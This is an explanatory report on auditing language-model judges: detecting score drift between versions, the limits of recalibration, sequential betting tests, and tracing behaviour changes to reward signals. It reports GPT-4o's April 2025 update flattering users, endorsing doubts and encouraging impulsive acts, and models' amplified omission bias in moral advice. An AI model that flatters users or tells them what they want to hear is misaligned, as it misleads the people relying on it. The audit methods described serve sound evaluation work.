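Claude Opus 4.6 had the steadiest verdicts in the tests without pressure, changing only 2% of them, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A school that lets students dispute their marks with the grader therefore needs to measure the effect of those disputes separately.

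## Detecting a change between versions of a judge

To find out whether a new version of a judge marks differently from the old one, an auditor gives both versions the same cases. Comparing this year's average mark with last year's would mix up a change in the judge with a change in the essays. The auditor therefore keeps an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with fixed human labels, and uses it in five steps:

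1. Choose anchors from the kind of case the judge handles in use, including some clearly good and some clearly bad ones, and have people label them.
2. Have each version score every anchor several times, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Compare the difference between the versions with the judge's noise floor.
4. If the difference is larger than the noise, work out whether the new marks are higher or lower overall, put the cases in a different order, or barely distinguish between cases.
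5. Recalibrate the new marks, rescore old cases or withhold the new version, depending on the result.

When the judge gives verdicts instead of marks, the simplest measure is the share of anchors whose verdict changes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a similar measure in *RADE* for updates to any language-model system. They point out that a change is not necessarily a failure, because the new outcomes may be better. Comparing the changed verdicts with the human labels shows whether they improved.

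### Five upgrades to an essay grader

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of 12 models on 2,377 essays, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, shows how large these changes can be. On the 1000-point ENEM scale, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the models' severity differed by 15–33% of the scale, while pairs of trained human raters differed by about 1%.

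All 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether essays with higher human marks also get higher marks from the judge, so taking 200 points off every essay would leave the correlation unchanged. Someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would not see the 219-point spread.

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table gives their results on the ENEM essays.

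| Upgrade | Change in average mark | Distance from human reference | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
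| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were too large to be due to chance. Sunkavalli tested this by repeatedly reversing the sign of the score change for randomly chosen essays, which shows how large the average change could get by chance if both versions were equally severe. The changes went in different directions even within one model family, with Sonnet becoming more lenient after one upgrade and much harsher after the next.

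Sunkavalli expected "silent drift", in which severity shifts while agreement with human marks stays the same. Weighted kappa, which compares the marks themselves, changed measurably in four of the five upgrades, which refuted the hypothesis. But the table also shows that a developer who tracked only correlation would have noticed very little. When Sonnet 4.6 became 133 points harsher than its predecessor, its correlation with human marks rose slightly.

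To test directly for a change in severity, an auditor has both versions mark the same essays and divides the average change in marks by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of essays. A ratio above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be noise. In simulations using the study's marks, a monitor with only 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4–6% of tests.

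The monitor had too few essays to detect the 19-point shift in Opus, which required about 100. The standard deviation of the score changes ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the upgrade. At 47 points, the standard error is 10.5 with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100, so a 19-point shift is 1.8 standard errors with 20 essays and 4 with 100. An auditor should decide how large a shift would matter before choosing the number of anchor essays.

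This test needs only the two versions' marks. The human marks show whether the new version is better, as it was for Nova, or worse, as it was for Sonnet 4.6. The auditor should also store the old version's marks, because that version may become unavailable. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform stopped serving Sonnet 4, and it never marked the English essays.

All the models ran on one hosted platform, so changes in the serving software may have contributed to the shifts.

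### Why recalibration repairs only one kind of change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ from an old one. They treat a judge as a function that assesses a case on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and combines the assessments into a score:

$$s = g\big(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_K z_K + b\big)$$

Each $z_k$ is the assessment on one criterion, $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, and $b$ is an offset. The function $g$ converts the total into a score, with higher totals giving higher scores.

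- A change in $b$ moves the origin of the scale, so every case shifts up or down together.
- A change in the relative weights alters the order of the cases. If grammar starts to count for more, a tidy but thin essay can overtake a careless but well-argued one.
- If $g$ becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives almost every case the same score.

Four invented essay marks show why these changes need different responses.

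| Essay | Old version | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 520 | 460 | 560 | 540 |
| X | 600 | 540 | 480 | 540 |
| Y | 600 | 540 | 620 | 540 |
| Z | 700 | 640 | 520 | 560 |
| Average | 605 | 545 | 545 | 545 |

The average mark falls by 60 points in all three cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The obvious recalibration is to add 60 points to every new mark. In the case where only the origin moved, this restores all four old marks exactly.

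Where the order changed, adding 60 points to the new marks corrects the average but not the individual marks. Essay W ends up with 620, which is 100 points above its old mark, and Z with 580, which is 120 below. No formula that keeps higher marks above lower ones can fix this, because W used to score below Z and now scores above it. Converting the old marks to the new scale also fails, because essays X and Y both had 600 and now have 480 and 620, and a formula that uses only the old mark would give them the same converted mark. Old and new marks become comparable only if one version marks all the essays.

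If the new version gives W, X and Y the same mark, no formula can recover the differences between them from their marks. The school has to keep the old version or find instructions that make the new one tell them apart.

Zhang and Yang prove the general result. Suppose two cases differ by $u_k$ on criterion $k$. The old version ranks them by the sign of $\sum_k w_k u_k$, where $w_k$ are its weights, and the new version does the same with its own weights. If the new weights are all the same positive multiple of the old ones, the two signs always match and an order-preserving recalibration exists. Otherwise, some combination of differences gives opposite signs. If the cases include such a pair, no order-preserving recalibration can reproduce the new version's scores from the old ones.

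In Sunkavalli's data, recalibration worked much as this model predicts. After the upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, a year group of equal ability would have appeared to drop by 133 points. Adjusting each version's marks to match human marks on 100 anchors reduced the false drop to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across sets of anchors.

The gain for individual essays was smaller. Across the panel, adding a constant based on 100 anchors reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160, and using only 10 anchors reduced it to 167. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Recalibration cut this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of the essays.

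Adding a single constant to every mark can also be too simple a correction, even when the order of the essays is intact. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models marked strong essays more harshly than weak ones, which compressed the scale. Correcting this requires stretching the marks as well as shifting them. The pattern was reversed on another set, so a correction that suits one exam may make the marks for another worse.

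### What happened to Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

To test their model, Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of open models with fixed weights, so no provider could change them unannounced. The judges scored 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions. The 48 anchors were 12 sound proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. In the table, shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and the last column gives the gap between sound and flawed anchors relative to the spread within each group.

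| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Gap between sound and flawed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.9 → 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.0 → 3.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.7 → 0.2 |

The main difference between the two versions of Qwen was a shift in the origin of the scoring scale. The shift was about the same size on the anchors and the other proposals, and the new version was more lenient towards weak, average and strong proposals alike.

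The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order. Its average score on the other proposals barely changed because large shifts cancelled out. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4 agreed best with the reviewers' soundness scores of the six models, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29–0.35 for the others. Even when a new version is a better judge, its scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

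The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one, giving the same score to 93% of those outside the anchor set. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. It failed to turn these assessments into different scores. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in scores, while changing the temperature made almost no difference. On 48 code-review tasks, the same model became more lenient but continued to use different scores, so a judge that passes an audit on one kind of work may still fail on another.

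Zhang and Yang also tested whether the shifts came from differences in what the two versions knew. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual summary of each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero, and irrelevant background text had at least as much effect.

The researchers then tried to recalibrate Qwen by multiplying the old scores by one number and adding another. When they fitted this formula on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed about three-quarters of the average shift, but it removed less than 8% of the variation in the shift between proposals. The researchers treat this as a sign that the judge had changed in ways a formula can't capture. For Qwen, much of that variation is probably noise, because two measurements of the same proposal's shift correlated at only 0.25. For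 Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so scores for different proposals did shift by different amounts. The formula usually failed to correct even Gemma's average shift.

### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang use these results to design an audit of about 200 calls, roughly enough to score 48 anchors twice with each version. The auditor asks three questions in order, starting with the one about the most serious failure.

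| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half of the scores are identical, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings do between runs | Rescore the cases or keep the old version |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Recalibrate on the anchors |

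The anchors must include both good and bad cases. Among random draws of eight anchors, 62% lacked the mix needed to measure the gap. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough for healthy judges.

The thresholds were partly based on the three upgrades, so Zhang and Yang tested them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the decisions changed. The stronger of two DeepSeek models was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the weaker one. Both still scored sound proposals clearly higher than flawed ones, and the audit recommended recalibration each time.

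For the GPT pair, the researchers also scored 220 other proposals. Those scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of decisions changed, so the anchors gave the right direction but too low an estimate of the problem. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced the share of changed decisions to 19%. It did not change which proposals made the top 30%, because the recalibration formula preserves their order.

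The question about order is harder to apply than the table suggests. In every pair with a published noise floor (Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GPT), the two versions agreed with each other on rank less than either version agreed with itself. Anyone applying the audit literally would therefore have to rescore even for Qwen and GPT, which the researchers class as changes of origin.

An auditor needs to know how much of the reordering exceeds the noise. Suppose a conference uses the judge to select its top 30% of proposals. Between two runs of the same Qwen version, 24–29% of that selection changed, and the upgrade changed about 12 percentage points more than the average of those rates. The excess was 35 points for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, although the study's headline figure for Mistral is that 59% of the selection changed. An appendix gives 34–52% for the same three upgrades, with Mistral at the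 lower end. Tie-breaking may explain the difference, since most of Mistral's scores were identical.

### A changed judge or changed cases

In everyday use, the cases and the judge often change at the same time. Suppose a school's average essay mark falls from 610 in June to 560 in November, after an update to the grader. When the new version marks the June essays again, their average is 570. The update accounts for 40 points of the fall, and the other 10 come from differences between the essays. This assumes the update affects both sets of essays equally, which the school could test by also marking the November essays with the old version. The assumption may not hold, since Gemma's scores for weak and strong proposals shifted in opposite directions.

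A judge that has not changed can also become less accurate when the cases it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift", although the judge would still give the old cases the same marks. Anchors cannot reveal this problem because they stay the same when the incoming cases change, so the auditor also needs a sample of recent cases with human labels. If the anchor scores are steady but the judge's agreement with the human labels on recent cases falls, the cases have probably changed.

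Kleinkop and colleagues studied the effect with customer-service conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. After 214 conversations, they abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Throughout each run, an optimiser periodically rewrote the judge's instructions to match recent human scores. With one method, which rewrote only the scoring rubric, the error was 54% lower than with the original instructions just before the change, 8% higher just after it, and 32% lower by the end of the run.

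The paper's figures imply that the error with the original instructions fell at the change, from about 0.8 points to 0.6. The optimised instructions probably lost their advantage because they fitted the earlier cases too closely. So recalibrating a judge on recent cases can make it more fragile when the cases change again.

### Changes under the same model name

An auditor who knows about an upgrade can test it in advance, but providers can also change a model without notice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, drew attention to this risk by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy in distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. They also measured an early noise floor, the rate at which a single version disagrees with itself, which *A Calibrated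 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports as 2.8% or 7.0%.

Chen and colleagues could name the versions they compared, but some model names refer to whichever version the provider currently serves. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one such name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

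*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a large change in results under a dated model name, which should be safer than an undated one. In the experiment, a program chose between 11 ways of prompting a model and learned from GPT-4o's verdicts which ones to use more often. Liu measured how strongly the preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks. This carry-over effect averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the dated model name and procedure were the same.

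Liu concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model, but this is an inference. The requests went through a third-party service, which could have changed or mishandled them. When Liu repeated the test through another service on 27 June, the strong effect returned. Eight results of exactly zero could also mean the program was not receiving usable verdicts. Liu excluded another set of GPT-4o results with zero values as a data error. Scoring anchors through both services on the same day would have helped distinguish a model change from a fault in one of the services.

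### Betting on the anchors

To catch unannounced changes, an auditor has to test repeatedly, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 on average, and 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of raising at least one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried a common method, which runs a z-test after every new anchor score to compare the judge's recent average gap from the human labels with its original gap. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

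Li replaces these tests with a betting e-process, a running series of bets that the judge has changed. The process starts with one unit of imaginary money and works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores every anchor on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor converts each score $y$ and its human label $h$ into a gap, $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, and records the average gap $q$.
2. During monitoring, the judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary cases.
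3. To bet that the judge has become harsher, the auditor multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda(q - g)$. The stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier anchor scores and is small enough to keep the money from going below zero. A separate bet with the opposite sign covers a more lenient judge.
4. The auditor raises an alarm when the money in any bet reaches a fixed threshold.

If the judge has not changed, the average of $g$ is still $q$, so the money is multiplied by 1 on average and the bet is a fair game. Under Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the money in such a game has at most a $1/M$ chance of ever growing from 1 to $M$, no matter how often someone checks. Li's first dataset has five scoring criteria and two directions for each, which makes ten bets. With a threshold of 100, each bet has at most a 1% chance of ever causing a false alarm, so the chance that at least one of them does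 is at most 10%.

A change in the judge makes the game favourable. If the judge's scores fall by 0.152 on every anchor, the gap $g$ falls by 0.076, and with a stake of 1 the money grows by 7.6% per anchor. The money passes 100 after 63 anchors, or 315 ordinary cases if the judge scores an anchor after every fifth one. In Li's experiment, where a stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by 0.152 on average, the median delay was 370 cases.

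These bets can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product because the product has no influence on the anchors. Suppose a company uses the judge to monitor a chatbot. A second e-process tracks the judge's scores for the chatbot's answers and raises an alarm when those scores fall. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of cases afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed. If they trigger no alarm by then, the verdict is that the chatbot got worse.

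The waiting period matters because a harsher judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, and the alarm for the chatbot may go off before the one for the judge. With a stricter judging prompt, Li's method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 29 of 120 runs when it waited 50 cases, and in 10 when it waited 300. On the second dataset, where the prompt lowered scores more, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 120 runs with the 300-case wait. The method can also fail with too few anchors. In a test with an artificial change in the judge, it attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs when it used 50 anchors and scored one only every 20 cases.

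Li also tested a real change of model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and a score every five cases, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the alarms came before the change. On the second dataset, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. The lack of misattributions is weak evidence, because the product's alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them, so the stricter prompt was a harder test.

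The chatbot may also have got worse when the method attributes a change to the judge. This was true in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, because the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together. A developer then has to recalibrate the judge and check the chatbot again. The method also misses some declines when only the chatbot gets worse. It identified the problem in 41 of 60 such runs on the first dataset and 56 of 60 on the second.

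Because the method pools anchors from all topics, it could be slow to detect a change in how the judge marks a single topic, such as computer code. The human labels can also go out of date. If a school gives the grader a new rubric, the anchor marks may shift because the grader is following it correctly. The school then needs people to mark the anchors again under the new rubric and must record a new baseline before it resumes monitoring.

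## Tracing a change in judgement back to the reward signal

Anchor essays can show that a grader's new version is 40 points more lenient than the old one, but not why. The developer needs to know the cause to choose the right repair. They may have added a reward signal, trained on different example answers, moved the model to new servers or rewritten the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

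### Four tests of cause

The easiest test needs no access to the training process. The auditor sends both versions of the model the same questions, with the same system prompt and settings. The questions should go directly to the provider, because apps add their own text. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that Anthropic's command-line client for Claude by default added a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering to every question. Huang also compared answers obtained through such clients with answers obtained directly from the provider. The share of answers in a usable format differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5, although the two sets of answers were also collected on different dates. If a model's weights are public, the auditor can run both versions on the same computer, which also rules out changes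 in how the provider runs the model.

The other tests need an open model or the developer's help. To find the training stage where a behaviour appeared, the auditor gives the same cases to several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The usual stages are pretraining on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints from five model families. It tests each checkpoint on 81 versions of every question: the bare question, and 40 pairs of prompts in which one suggests the right answer and the other a wrong one. The pairs help distinguish a model that shifts towards any suggestion from one that shifts only towards correct suggestions.

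To find out which reward signal favours the behaviour, the auditor uses each signal separately to score answers to the same prompt, some with the behaviour and some without. The most direct test is to remove the suspected signal, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Retraining a model can change its biases even when the training data stays the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained the same models on the same data three times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. A developer who removes a reward signal and retrains only once could therefore attribute a drop in bias to the removal when the change of seed caused it.

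| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests, system prompt and serving | Whether the shift comes from the model itself | Which part of training caused it |
| Checkpoints before and after each stage | The stage at which the behaviour appeared | Which data or signal in that stage caused it, and whether an earlier stage prepared it |
| Matched outputs scored with each signal | Which signals favour the behaviour | Whether they had enough weight to change the model |
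| Retraining without one signal, with several seeds | Whether the behaviour depends on that signal in this training run | Whether the signal would have the same effect in a different mix |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

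OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

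This can happen even when no signal is obviously faulty. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off an answer that agrees with a false claim, and the thumbs signal adds 1 point. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the combined reward for false agreement is $0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 1 = -0.2$, which still discourages false agreement, but less than the primary signal alone. With $\beta = 0.25$ and a model that wrongly agrees 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, the rate after training is 16% with the combined reward, compared with 5% with the primary signal alone.

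The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports that each change looked beneficial on its own. Suppose one of these changes had the same effect on the odds of false agreement as the thumbs signal did.

| Rate of false agreement | Without the other change | With the other change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs signal | 5% | 16% |
| With the thumbs signal | 16% | 39% |

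In the table, each change alone adds 11 percentage points, but together they add 34. A developer who tested them separately would underestimate their combined effect. The thumbs signal's contribution also depends on the recipe. Adding it to the old recipe raises the rate by 11 points, while removing it from the new one lowers the rate by 23.

The update passed OpenAI's checks partly because none of the offline tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Results from the behaviour tests that did exist generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were not asked to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it.

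The A/B test was a poor check on this particular error. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should score well on thumbs-up ratings, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering. A held-out set of comparisons has the same weakness if it was labelled by the workforce that labelled the training data. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable test results, and it chose to release the model.

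There is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery, since the behaviour appeared with the new version and restoring the old one brought back more balanced answers. The evidence that the thumbs signal in particular was responsible is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports reward scores for matched answers or results from a model retrained without the signal. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

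### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives much better evidence, though the problem it describes is much less serious. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were usually harmless metaphors, and OpenAI did not look further until the numbers jumped again with GPT-5.4.

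The next analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference.

To test the reward, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task, all written by the model during reinforcement learning. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, those answers should score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, and the creature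 answers would score higher in 16 or more of 21 datasets by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

These answers were matched by task but not edited, so those that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test whether the word itself or the playfulness raised the score by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again. The difference hardly matters for tracing the habit, because a reward for playfulness would also make goblins more common if playful answers tended to mention them.

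The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. However, OpenAI found that the frequency of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. A later release, GPT-5.5, supports this conclusion because it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

### How reused outputs carry a habit forward

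GPT-5.5 could pick up the habit from its training data as well as from a reward. OpenAI searched the examples used for its supervised fine-tuning and found many that contained goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. A reward signal gives playful answers higher scores.
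2. Some of those answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.
4. Developers reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model imitates them and produces goblins more readily, so more of the answers in the next round of reinforcement learning contain one.

A simple model shows when the loop grows. Let $p_0$ be the rate of the habit in ordinary text, $s$ the share of examples that come from the previous model, and $k$ the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies a rare habit. If the previous model's rate is $p_t$, the next model's rate is

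$$p_{t+1} = k\,\big[(1-s)\,p_0 + s\,p_t\big]$$

The habit keeps growing while it is rare if $k \times s$ is above 1, and levels off if $k \times s$ is below 1. The table uses invented numbers, with $p_0 = 0.1\%$ and $k = 3$. The first model learns only from ordinary text, and the developer removes the reward signal before training the fourth.

| Model | Half of the examples reused | A fifth of the examples reused |
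|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Second | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| Third | 1.05% | 0.49% |
| Fourth, signal removed | 0.58% | 0.18% |
| Fifth | 0.34% | 0.12% |

With half of the examples reused, the habit still appears in the fifth model's output more than three times as often as in ordinary text, two generations after the signal disappeared. Someone who looked only at that model's reward signals would find nothing wrong. A grader's generosity could persist in the same way if developers reused its marked essays as examples.

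OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the developer prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Because OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data together, a later fall in goblin mentions will not show how much each had contributed. The search of the GPT-5.5 data shows that reused examples could have carried the habit forward, but OpenAI does not report comparing models trained with and without them.

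### Moral advice before and after chat tuning

A change in moral advice is harder to recognise than a change in the number of goblins, because people often dispute the right answer. Researchers therefore look for answers that contradict each other. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found two such inconsistencies by comparing models with people on realistic dilemmas.

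The first was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, which was stronger in the models than in people. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. So a model might advise someone to stay in a worthwhile job they hate when asked "Do you stay?" but be undecided when asked "Do you quit?"

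The other inconsistency was a tendency to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked about both a course of action and its opposite. The wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. This bias could reverse the advice a user received.

To find the source of the biases, the team compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned for chat showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, so fine-tuning does not always produce these biases. Maier attributes them to tuning based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

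The comparison shows only that the biases appeared somewhere in the chat tuning of one model family. Chat tuning normally includes supervised examples and preference training, and the study did not test a checkpoint between them. The model could have learned to recommend inaction from cautious example answers, before any reward was applied. *OMIT the Action* (2026) adds that omission bias was measured on only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few model families.

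### Four parts of a yes-or-no answer

An auditor needs to identify the kind of yes-no bias a model has before looking for its cause. Suppose a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" It may favour the word "no", favour whichever option comes last, or tend to avoid affirming anything. Huang separated these possibilities by asking ten models, in 23 configurations, 1.35 million questions about 20 moral dilemmas.

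Huang's method divides an answer into four parts:

- Stance is the model's view of the dilemma itself.
- Position is a pull towards the option printed first or last.
- Word is a pull towards "yes" or "no" that remains when the order of the options varies.
- Verdict is a pull towards affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes, even when the answers are neutral labels such as A and B.

Let $d_1$ be the yes-no bias when "yes" comes first and $d_2$ the bias when "no" comes first, on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" and +1 always answering "yes". The word effect is their average, and the position effect is half their difference:

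$$\text{word} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d_1$ was −0.91 and $d_2$ about −0.48, which gives a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. The model therefore favoured the word "no" and the last option. With neutral labels, its verdict effect was only +0.04. A developer who saw the large bias and searched for a reward that discouraged approval would probably be looking for the wrong cause.

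GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite pattern. Its ordinary yes-no bias was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so a standard test with reversed questions would not have detected a problem. But its verdict effect was +0.42, the largest in the study, meaning it tended to agree both that it approved of something and that it opposed it.

The size of such effects depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang first swapped only the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question, Luna's verdict effect fell to +0.13, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Asking the model to state its decision in its own words avoids answer labels. Two other models read these free-text answers and recorded the decisions, agreeing on 99.3% of them.

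### A shift under an unchanged identifier

Huang also recorded a change that reward training is unlikely to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions in June and August 2026, through the same client and under the same model identifier. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. Yet with reasoning switched off, the effect of option order fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the yes-no bias stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care.

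The estimate of the fall is imprecise because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but the fall was 41–48% in two larger comparisons. For comparison, two other Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time when Huang asked them identical questions two to four weeks apart.

If Anthropic's documentation is right, the weights did not change, so new reward training cannot be the cause. That leaves the serving layer, which includes the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling method. Huang could not identify which part had changed. An auditor tracking only the yes-no bias would have seen no change, while one tracking only the order effect might have attributed the change to a new reward.

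### Evidence for earlier stages of training

Several studies attribute models' biases more to pretraining or supervised fine-tuning than to preference training. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each model's usual instruction data, with three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well the groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both separations were weak, and only the one by pretraining was statistically significant.

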